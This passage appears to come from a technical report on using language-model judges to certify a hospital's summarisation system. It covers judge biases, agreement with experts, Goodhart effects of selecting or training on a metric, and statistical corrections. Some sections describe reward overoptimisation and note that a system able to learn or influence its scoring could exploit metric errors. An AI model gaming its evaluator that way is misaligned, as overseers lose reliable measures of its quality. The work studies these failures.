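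Norman and colleagues instead correlated verdicts with the difference in length between naturally occurring answers. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, and they concluded that length bias had become small, at least under their grading prompt. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, controlled the content and found that GPT-4o-mini, one of the same judges, preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers 100% of the time. It penalised obvious padding, which may be why raw length explains so little of the variation in verdicts. The bias seems to favour text that sounds more substantial. In their tests of 15 judges, it was strong in several cheap models and small in most frontier models, though they tested some frontier models on only one set of answers.

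Frontier judges can also favor answers that appear to cite sources. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and citation markers to answers without changing their substance. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 50.9% of the time, although the right verdict was a tie. If the hospital's judge has a similar preference when grading single summaries, a prompt that tells the model to mention its sources could lower the proxy loss without making any summary more accurate.

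### The judge's own text

Judges may also favour text that they or a related model wrote. One proposed mechanism is familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that connects self-preference to the probability a judge assigns to a text, and a model naturally assigns high probability to its own writing.

A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because a strong judge's answers may actually be better. One can control for this by comparing its verdict with those of outside judges on the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used this method on medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the preference. Revealing which model wrote each answer unexpectedly reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

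*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when the judge did not know the source. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. This may be compatible with the result on medical answers, because Chae and colleagues had judges grade selections rather than generated text, which removed the differences in writing style that remained in the medical answers.

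The effect is often small for related models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge raised the win rates of their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points compared with other judges, while a Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, provides the most relevant evidence for a risk bound because it concerns verdicts on single outputs. Across 7,489 of them, after allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. A hospital that uses one company's models both to write and to judge its summaries may therefore get a proxy risk that is slightly too low.

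### Answers the judge could not have written

Some apparent self-preference comes from the judge's own errors on the task. A judge that gets a maths problem wrong will tend to approve its own wrong answer because it can't detect the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checks how often the judge also approves a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess for its own answer as self-preference. The remaining approvals would occur whoever wrote the answer, because the judge has to recall or work out what is right to reject a plausible wrong answer.

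A direct test would sort questions by whether the judge can solve them and compare its accuracy on the two groups. Norman and colleagues did not do that, but they did compare the same judges on two benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench uses mathematics, coding and other questions and records which answer is correct. The figures are the shares of verdicts that matched the labels, leaving out human ties on MT-Bench:

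| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |

GPT-4o matches human preferences almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6, but on correctness it is much closer to guessing, which would give about 50%. So a judge can agree well with people about which answer is nicer and still be unable to tell which is right. The best judges had largely overcome this problem on JudgeBench by early 2026, and GPT-5.4 might have done better if the researchers had not switched off its reasoning. But a judge weaker than the system it grades could easily have the same problem as GPT-4o on harder questions.

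A judge that is given a reference does not have to find the answer itself. This is probably why TASER matched human ratings of single translations better with a reference than without one.

### The grading prompt

A judge's standard comes partly from its prompt, so rewording the prompt can change the standard. Hisada and colleagues graded the same responses with two translations of each criterion. When the translations differed only in phrasing, 10.7% of verdicts changed, not much more than the 7.3% that changed when the wording was identical. When one translation adapted the criterion to Japanese practice, 25.5% of verdicts changed, which is appropriate if the original criteria were wrong for Japan.

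Agreement with the physicians also depends on the judge's settings. Qwen3.8-27B agreed best with its reasoning switched off, with an F1 of 0.851, compared with 0.820 at a low reasoning setting. The hospital should therefore settle on the judge, its settings and its prompt before certification, because changing any of them creates a new proxy loss that needs a new bound.

### How well judges agree with experts

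HealthBench contains 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response meets a criterion, and *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a Gemma 4 judge against them. Hisada and colleagues used a smaller set of verdicts from Japanese physicians. The tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. A GPT-5 judge and professionals each chose between a model's work and a person's. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared percentage scores on business cases. *MKA* (2026) had judges and people check professional work for objective items such as computed values and required fields.

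| Study | Measure | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO*, Gemma 4 31B | F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Hisada and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | F1 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| Hisada and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol | F1 | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
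| *MKA* | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |

Judges seem about as good as experts. Their higher scores in medicine don't show that they are better there, because the Japanese study scored judges and physicians differently. Hisada and colleagues scored each judge against labels that physicians had settled after discussing their disagreements, but scored individual physicians against each other. If two physicians each matched the settled label 86% of the time, with independent errors, they would agree with each other only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), which is close to what the study found. So the best judge may be about as accurate as one physician, and GPT-6.1 Sol may be less accurate.

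The GDPval figures are also weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than they appear. The measure gives half credit when one side declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so a judge that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. Agreement was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because the judge is related to them. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the judge could not grade them reliably, for example when a task required internet access.

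A judge can match the human agreement rate most easily where people disagree most. On HealthBench, physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and a judge can't agree with both sides. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and that the disagreement was mostly specific to particular cases, especially borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of a split, but real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A hospital could therefore get more consistent labels by giving its doctors the full record than by looking for equally strict doctors.

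Where the standard is objective, a small gap between a judge and people can be large in relative terms. In *MKA*, the judge disagreed with people on 3.8% of verdicts, while people disagreed with each other on 0.2%. The paper describes this as reaching 96.4% of the human ceiling, but disagreement was 19 times as common with the judge as between people. That difference is serious for a hospital trying to certify a failure rate of a few per cent.

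Averages can hide disagreement too. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), which covers German tax law, all three experts gave the same grade to only 3 of 20 statements. The judge's ranking of a larger set still followed the experts' average closely, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This correlation is good evidence that the judge orders answers sensibly, but it doesn't show whether the judge's grades are too high.

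Raw agreement also depends on how researchers treat ties. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a κ of only about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a κ of about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out. Removing these close calls makes a judge look better because they are difficult to judge.

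Measuring agreement takes human labels, which are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects a small subset of outputs for people to label, on which several models agree with the judge about as much as they do on the whole set. This reduced the average error in estimated judge–human correlation by 18.7% compared with random selection. The method is useful for deciding whether a judge is worth considering, but the standard risk bounds require a random sample, so the hospital should not reuse the subset as if it were one.

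### When removing a bias makes scores worse

An obvious response to length bias is to estimate it and subtract it. Xu and colleagues show why comparisons alone can't support this. Let θ be an answer's true quality, let x be 1 if the answer is long and 0 if it is short, and let c be the judge's liking for length. In the usual model, the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b depends only on

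(θₐ − θ_b) + c(xₐ − x_b)

apart from any position effect. Now raise the quality of every long answer by 1 and lower c by 1. The expression stays the same for every pair, so the judge's choices would look the same too. Either the long answers are better or the judge likes length, and no number of comparisons can tell which. In their experiments, 26 times as many comparisons added no information at all about c.

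Software still returns an estimate because it assumes in advance that length and quality are unrelated. This assumption is false on SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher ratings. When Xu and colleagues corrected for length there, the correction removed real differences in quality, and the share of the best summaries that the judge recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43, averaged over 20 articles. On answer pairs built so that the worse answer looks more attractive, a correction fitted to human labels raised agreement with people from 0.58 to 0.86.

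So the hospital has to find out whether length is misleading for its own summaries. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content, which separates c from quality. Another option is to keep the correction only if it improves agreement with a few trusted labels. With 40 trusted comparisons for each set of 30 answers, this check kept the correction for 59% of the sets where length was misleading and for none of the sets where length was a real sign of quality.

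Telling the judge to ignore presentation can also stop it from favoring answers with more complete evidence. Zhao and colleagues wrote five grading prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to a strict order to disregard citations and declare ties. They tested them on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a step of its supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time under the plain prompt, 71.5% of the time under the second-strictest and 11% under the strictest. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 100% to 2%. Nearly all the verdicts that no longer favored the complete answer were ties.

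The strictest prompt was a deliberate stress test, but the second-strictest, an instruction to put correctness first, resembles prompts that people use. An ordinary check would have missed the damage, because the judges still recognised plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time. Zhao and colleagues restored the lost distinctions by having a model rewrite each answer as a neutral record of its content and then compare the records. This brought the three commercial judges back to 97–100%, at five to six times the cost. In single grading, a similar instruction to ignore everything but correctness might make a judge overlook omissions, which would lower its TPR.

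*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* openly accepts some loss of signal. It measures how much a judge's scores move when the formatting changes, then pulls all scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. But pulling scores inwards harms a tail bound in the same way as the middling grades that Kumar and colleagues' judges gave to bad answers, because it makes large losses look smaller. If the centre is 0.3 and the method halves each score's distance from it, a loss of 1 becomes 0.65.

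### From comparisons to single outputs

Most of the tests above measure whether the judge picks the better of two answers. A comparison cancels any scoring error that affects both answers equally. A judge that never detects missing allergies can still choose correctly between two summaries that both leave one out, as long as they differ in some other way. When it grades either summary alone, it misses the failure.

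Changing the judge can therefore change the loss substantially. Ayyagari found that average MT-Bench grades for the same answers differed by about 2 points out of 10 depending on the judge, or 0.22 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. *MeditronFO* compared its scores for one model with OpenAI's published HealthBench scores, which came from a GPT-4.1 judge. Its own judge scored the model 6.4 points lower on one part of the benchmark but higher on two others, so no single constant could convert one set of scores into the other.

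Even high agreement on single outputs doesn't determine a judge's error rates, as in the earlier example of three judges that each agreed with the doctors 95% of the time. In *MKA*, people marked about 30% of the items as failures, and the judge disagreed with them on 3.8% of all items. If all the disagreements were missed failures, the judge's TPR would be 0.87 and its FPR zero. If all were false alarms, its TPR would be 1 and its FPR 0.054. For a system that truly fails 5% of the time, the observed failure rate would be 4.4% in the first case and 10.2% in the second. With a limit of 8% and a large sample, the hospital would certify the system only in the first case.

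## Choosing the best-scoring prompt or model

A hospital that tests 20 prompts will usually keep the one with the best score. A prompt can score best because its summaries are good or because the judge happens to miss the kind of mistake it makes. Often both are partly true, so the chosen prompt tends to have a larger metric gap than the other candidates.

Splitting δ over the candidates accounts for the chance that one of the 20 prompts was tested on an easy sample of messages. It doesn't help if the judge misses a type of omission that prompt 7 often makes, because the judge will miss it on every sample, however large.

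Only errors that differ between candidates affect the choice. If a judge understates every prompt's failure rate by 5 points, the ranking stays the same, and the winner's true failure rate is 5 points above its measured rate, as it is for every other prompt. In practice, errors do differ between candidates, as Fiedler found when the same judge graded two models' answers.

### The best of twenty

Suppose the true quality of 20 prompts follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the metric adds an independent error with the same distribution to each prompt's score. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87 on average, so the best-scoring prompt's expected score is about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.

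Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that score is real. With both means at zero, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction here is one half, so the winner's expected true quality is 1.32 and the other 1.32 is error. The average error over all 20 prompts is still zero, so a hospital that checked the metric on a randomly chosen prompt would find no bias on average.

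The same calculation applies to failure rates. Suppose the prompts' true failure rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the judge's error for each prompt also has a standard deviation of 3 points. The prompt with the fewest flags then has an expected observed rate of 12.1% and an expected true rate of 16.0%. With α at 15% and a large sample, the hospital would usually certify it.

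The size of the error and the number of candidates change the result in different ways:

| Candidates | Standard deviation of error | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 2 | 4.18 | 0.84 | 3.34 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

With 20 candidates, the noisiest metric produces the highest winning score, but the winner it selects has the lowest true quality. Adding candidates raises both the winner's true quality and the amount by which its score overstates that quality. Both rise slowly, since the expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln N). So in this model, patients still benefit when the hospital picks the top-scoring prompt, but the certificate is less reliable because the winner's score is too good.

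### A few very large errors

Normal distributions produce few extreme values, and the result changes if the metric's errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose one candidate in 100 has a quirk that adds 10 to its score but doesn't affect its quality. With 20 candidates, there is an 18% chance that at least one has the quirk, and the winner's expected quality falls from 1.32 to about 1.09. With 500 candidates, about five have it, and one of them will almost certainly win. The winner's expected quality is then about 0.8, which is worse than with 20 candidates. Without quirks, the best-scoring of 500 would have averaged 2.15.

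Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider candidates whose score, the sum of quality and error, exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, the expected quality of these candidates falls back to the average of the whole pool, because a huge score is most likely due to an extreme error and so contains almost no information about quality. If the error instead has a thin enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

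Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but they also say that the independence assumption seems not to hold in practice. A loss between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it can still have quirks like the one above if some feature gives bad outputs a near-perfect score.

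Kanojia and colleagues report a real example, in which Russian text outscored correct Kazakh. Across all 16 language pairs, a language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 winning translations as the wrong language, although nine of those were false alarms. Belarusian was the worst case, with 63 of 198 flagged. A hospital that tested the metrics only on translations in the right language would not have discovered this error.

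### Picking a prompt, re-ranking outputs and training on the score

Picking one prompt from a short list is the mildest form of selection, partly because averaging over 500 messages removes most of the random error in the scores. The remaining error is mainly any mistake the metric makes consistently on one prompt's style.

With *re-ranking*, also called best-of-n sampling, the system writes n outputs for every message and delivers only the one with the best score. If the hospital re-ranks 20 summaries per message, and the summaries' true quality and the metric's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the overstatement of 1.32 recurs on every message. Any bound based on the same metric will then be too favourable.

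A good re-ranking metric has to distinguish between candidates that are all fairly good. Kanojia and colleagues found that their three metrics agreed closely over the full pool of translations, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. Among the translations that people had rated best in the WMT25 data, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Correlations always shrink when the range of quality is narrow, but a re-ranker has to work in that range. Even after the team had fixed the language problem, human raters scored its selected translations up to 17 points out of 100 below those of the best competing systems where the selector had not kept a candidate from one of the strongest models.

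Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested re-ranking on about 200 source texts per language. For each text, they drew eight translations by different WMT25 systems and checked whether the translation a metric ranked first also had the highest human score. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The largest MetricX-24 model succeeded 18.2% of the time in Chinese and 17.5% in Russian. Language models that compared the translations in pairs did better, succeeding up to 22.2% of the time in Chinese and 37.0% in Russian.

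Wu and colleagues conclude that the traditional metrics "completely fail" at this task. That is a bit harsh, because the human scores are noisy too. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation between annotators of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, so a second annotator would often have picked a different favourite. The higher agreement in Russian may also be why the judges did so much better there. Still, a metric that picks the best of eight candidates less than a fifth of the time brings little benefit to offset the bias it introduces.

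Training a model to raise its score puts the strongest pressure on the metric. Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of this. Because human labels were expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of outputs is from the original. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2 for n = 20 and 10 for n = 60,000.

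The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, with d as the square root of the divergence, it followed

gold score = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b and declines after that, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Normal, independent errors can't explain the decline, because they only make the gold score rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

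Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the problem, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, again a choice among normally distributed candidates, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the maximum divergence allowed. The comparisons give no reason to rate a response above average if it appears in none of them. One can therefore at best use the data to find the best of the responses that do appear, of which there are at most 2M, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows only as √(log M).

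In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling should not grow faster than the amount of relevant human data. In both studies, however, the gold standard was a reward model, so the results don't capture any errors that reward models share.

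Rubrics have the same problem when developers use them as a training signal. The translated rubric that Hisada and colleagues tested mistakenly required Brazilian emergency numbers. Every response lost the same number of points for this, so the error didn't affect the ranking. But training on that rubric could teach a model to give Japanese patients with chest pain a Brazilian phone number. A system that can learn how it is scored, or influence the scoring, could exploit errors that no test on earlier outputs would reveal, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for such systems.

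### The automatic and human rankings at WMT25

Machine translation offers a large natural experiment, because many teams optimise their systems with metrics and the WMT organisers then collect human ratings. In August 2025 the organisers published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), based on automatic scores alone. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that re-rank their outputs with similar metrics. To reduce this bias, they averaged five scores, two from prompted language models and three from the trained metrics MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi. They then rescaled the average to produce AutoRank, which gives the best system a score of 1 and the worst a score equal to the number of systems.

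Shy-hunyuan-MT, with 7 billion parameters, came first in every language pair but one. Human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro overall. These figures for translation from English come from the final report, with human scores out of 100:

| Into | Shy AutoRank | Gemini AutoRank | Shy human score | Gemini human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
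| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The organisers suggest that Shy's lead may have come from its training, which used a larger version of xCOMET and a prompted DeepSeek V3 model as rewards. The scores for Czech support this. Gemini scored slightly higher than Shy with both language model judges, as it did with the human raters, but Shy scored higher on the trained metrics, by 0.639 to 0.574 on xCOMET. Another entry, Laniqo, had one of the highest xCOMET scores for Czech but finished near the bottom of the 20 systems that people rated. Averaging the metrics didn't remove the bias, because several of them shared errors.

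Despite its metric training, Shy beat Gemini in Chinese, and in 10 language pairs it was the best system in the class limited to small open models. In Arabic, part of the problem was probably that it wrote the standard variety instead of the Egyptian one. Even so, a bound based on those automatic scores would have been far too favourable for a system that human raters gave 3.2 out of 100. In 2026, WMT decided not to release a preliminary automatic ranking.

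### Remedies

The hospital could choose its prompt with one metric and certify it with another. In the best-of-20 example, if the second metric's errors were independent of the first's, its expected score for the winner would be 1.32, the same as the true quality. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second metric would still overstate the winner's quality by 0.66. Two metrics trained on the same human ratings are therefore a poor pair. In one comparison with this weakness, Wu and colleagues re-ranked translations with a version of CometKiwi and measured the improvement with COMET and MetricX, so part of the apparent gain may be shared error.

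Choosing by a second metric can even make matters worse. In their chat experiment, Zollo and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to certify prompts and a helpfulness model to choose among them. The classifier may miss replies that politely comply with dangerous requests. If the helpfulness model gives those replies high scores, choosing by helpfulness will tend to select the prompts that produce them.

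Limiting the number of candidates reduces both the overstatement and quality. With normally distributed errors, going from 20 prompts to 5 lowers each from 1.32 to 0.82. A limit is more attractive when errors are occasionally very large, because a wider search can then lower quality. Developers who train on a score often limit the KL divergence instead. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalizing divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting divergence gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors, because a model can get an enormous average score by very rarely producing extreme outputs, which hardly changes the divergence.

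If the hospital knows about a particular error, it can block that error. Kanojia and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score of any translation that appeared to be in the wrong language, and the number of wrong-language winners fell from 154 to 0. However, the language identifier mistook some correct Indonesian translations for Malay, so the penalty lowered their scores too.

The most reliable remedy is to collect new human labels after the choice. Doctors could read 200 new summaries from the winning prompt. If they rejected 10, the exact binomial limit on the true failure rate would be a little over 8%, whatever metric had picked the prompt. The labeled summaries need to come from the winning prompt, since error rates measured on other prompts would miss the errors that helped it win. If the winner fails and the hospital tries the runner-up, it has to divide δ between the two tests.

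Retraining the proxy on new human data at regular intervals also helps during training. In Gao and colleagues' simplified model, it delays the decline in true quality, but the proxy still overstates quality as it does in the normal case. Selecting by human labels can also favour answers that the labellers were wrong to prefer. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. If doctors tend to accept summaries that sound confident, a hospital that picks prompts by their verdicts will end up with confident-sounding summaries.

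## Correcting a judge-based bound with human labels

If doctors read 200 new summaries, the hospital gets a valid limit on the true failure rate, but the judge's verdicts on thousands of other summaries go unused. Several methods combine the doctors' verdicts with the judge's. Each needs a calibration set in which every summary has both. The hospital uses this set to measure the judge's errors, then allows for them in the much larger set that only the judge has graded.

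In the earlier example, the lenient judge has a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.01. It has graded 10,000 summaries, and the limit α is 10%. If doctors also label 400 summaries and find 40 failures, and the judge flagged 20 of those 40 and about 1% of the 360 good summaries, then its error rates on the labelled summaries happen to match its true ones.

### Inverting the error rates

The observed failure rate rises in a straight line with the true rate, so the hospital can solve for the true rate:

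estimated failure rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language model judges. For the system with an observed rate of 8.35%, the correction gives (0.0835 − 0.01)/0.49 = 15%, which is the true rate.

The estimate is only as good as the measured error rates. Write p for the observed rate, π for the true rate, J for TPR − FPR and N for the number of judged outputs. The variance of the estimate is approximately

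[ p(1 − p)/N + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/failures labelled + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/good outputs labelled ] / J²

In the example, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% upper limit is about 19.4%. Uncertainty in the TPR accounts for 84% of the variance, because the hospital estimates it from only 40 failures. Sampling error from the 10,000 judged summaries accounts for less than 5%, so judging a million more would barely reduce the standard error.

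Lee and colleagues added a small adjustment for small samples and tested the resulting intervals on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the votes for calibration. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model.

The labelled set doesn't need the same failure rate as the system under test, provided that the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both, so the hospital could deliberately label extra failures. For a system at the 10% limit, the formula gives the smallest variance with about 140 failures and 260 good summaries. But to find 140 failures at a rate of one in ten, doctors would have to read about 1,400 summaries. They could plant errors in good summaries instead, but the correction would then be valid only if the judge caught planted errors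 as often as natural ones.

### Adding a measured correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's average and adds the average error that the human labels reveal:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (doctors' rate on the labelled set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

Suppose doctors label 400 summaries from the system whose true failure rate is 15%. The doctors reject 58 (14.5%) and the judge flags 32 (8.0%), so the measured correction is 6.5 points. Adding this to 8.35% gives an estimated failure rate of 14.85%.

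The correction works for any bounded loss, including grades. It is also right on average no matter how bad the judge is, because the judge's expected rate is the same on both sets and cancels out. A judge that flagged summaries at random would add noise but no bias.

PPI++ limits that noise with a weight λ:

estimate = doctors' rate on the labelled set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

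Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. The judge flagged 8.0% of the labelled summaries but 8.35% of the large set, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly easier than average. PPI++ therefore raises the doctors' 14.5% a little. Fiedler explains that the λ that minimises the variance is about π(1 − π)J / [p(1 − p)] when the judged set is large. This λ is about 0.8 for this judge and shrinks to zero as J does, so an uninformative judge does little harm to the estimate.

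Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, PPI needs labels from a population with the same failure rate. Suppose the 400 labels came from an older prompt with a 10% failure rate, and the judge would flag 5.9% of its outputs. The measured correction would be 4.1 points, and PPI would estimate the new system's failure rate at 12.45% instead of 15%. If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, Rogan–Gladen would still give 15% on average. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast when they simulated a change in the true rate between the labelled and judged sets.

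### Moving the pass mark

A hospital that only needs a yes or no can leave the observed rate alone and change the mark it has to beat. Feng and colleagues do this in their *Noisy but Valid* test. They start from α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, the limit on flags that came to 5.9% for this judge, and lower it to allow for chance in the judged sample and in both measured error rates:

pass mark = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/failures labelled + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/good outputs labelled ]

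The factor 1.645 sets the chance of a wrong pass at about 5%. In the example, the square root is 0.95 points, so the pass mark is about 4.3%. The system with an observed rate of 8.35%, which passed when the hospital used the judge's verdicts uncorrected, now fails by a wide margin. Its own 400 labels would probably contain about 60 failures rather than 40, but that would raise the mark only to 4.5%.

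The test is also difficult for good systems to pass. An observed rate of 4.3% corresponds to a true failure rate of 6.8%, so a system needs a true rate below 6.8% to have a better than even chance of passing. Using the judge makes the test worse, because that threshold would be 7.5% if the hospital ignored the judge and tested the 400 human labels by the same kind of approximation.

The break-even rate of 6.8% is a little too high because it assumes 40 failures among the 400 labels. A system with a 6.8% failure rate would produce only about 27, which would make the TPR estimate less certain. If the labels come from the system itself, the break-even rate is closer to 6.2%.

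The next table compares the methods on the same data. It includes the strict judge from earlier (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.12) and uses the 40 labelled failures throughout. Each figure is the true failure rate below which a system is expected to pass at α = 10%.

| Method | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| *Noisy but Valid* test | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Plain PPI | 8.0% | 7.3% |
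| PPI++ | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Judge's error rates known exactly | 9.2% | 9.2% |

A weak judge can thus be worse than none, but this depends on the method. The *Noisy but Valid* test and Rogan–Gladen use the doctors' verdicts only to measure the judge's error rates. They don't directly use the number of the 400 summaries that the doctors rejected, which is the most direct evidence in the labelled set. PPI++ uses that count and weights the judge's verdicts by how useful they are, so it does better than the human labels alone with either judge. Plain PPI gives the judge's verdicts full weight, and the strict judge rejects so many acceptable summaries that the corrected estimate is noisier than the doctors' rejection rate.

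Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test beats human labels alone. If a system fails 7% of the time and the judge's FPR is 0.01, the judge needs a TPR of about 0.75. Lee and colleagues find a similar condition for Rogan–Gladen. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, its J must be at least 0.71, and that is enough only when half of the outputs fail. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

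### Experiments and the cost of not knowing the judge

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and three public datasets. On two sets of online comments, small language models predicted whether each comment was toxic or hateful, and a larger model judged whether the prediction was right. On the third, SafeRLHF, the judge decided whether replies from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, were unsafe. The researchers drew new samples 1,000 times in each setting and counted how often each method passed a bad system or rejected a good one.

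All the methods kept wrong passes to about 5%. The *Noisy but Valid* test rejected fewer good systems than a test using human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and more when it was not. In one simulation with the TPR fixed at 0.95, the judge no longer helped by the time the FPR had risen to 0.5. PPI-based tests usually did better than the *Noisy but Valid* test, as in the table above.

No practical method matched a test that used the judge's true error rates, a difference the researchers call the "Oracle Gap". In the worked example, this is the difference between 6.8% and 9.2%, and the hospital can't close it by judging more outputs, because the uncertainty comes from the human labels. The researchers suggest using prior knowledge to narrow the range of possible error rates, such as knowing that a particular judge catches at least 80% of failures. Narrowing the range helped in their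 experiments, especially with few labels. But if the assumed range is wrong, the test may pass bad systems more often than it should, so the hospital would need good evidence for the range.

Two of their illustrations show how much an estimate from 25 labels can vary. Both used the same judge and the same classifier, which was wrong 41% of the time, but the estimated FPR was 0.53 in one draw and 0 in the other. The estimate of 0.53 set the pass mark so high that the test wrongly certified the classifier at a limit of 30%. The researchers picked these draws to show disagreements between methods, so the draws are not typical, but a hospital with 25 labels could not tell if its own draw was unlucky.

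### Youden's J as a warning sign

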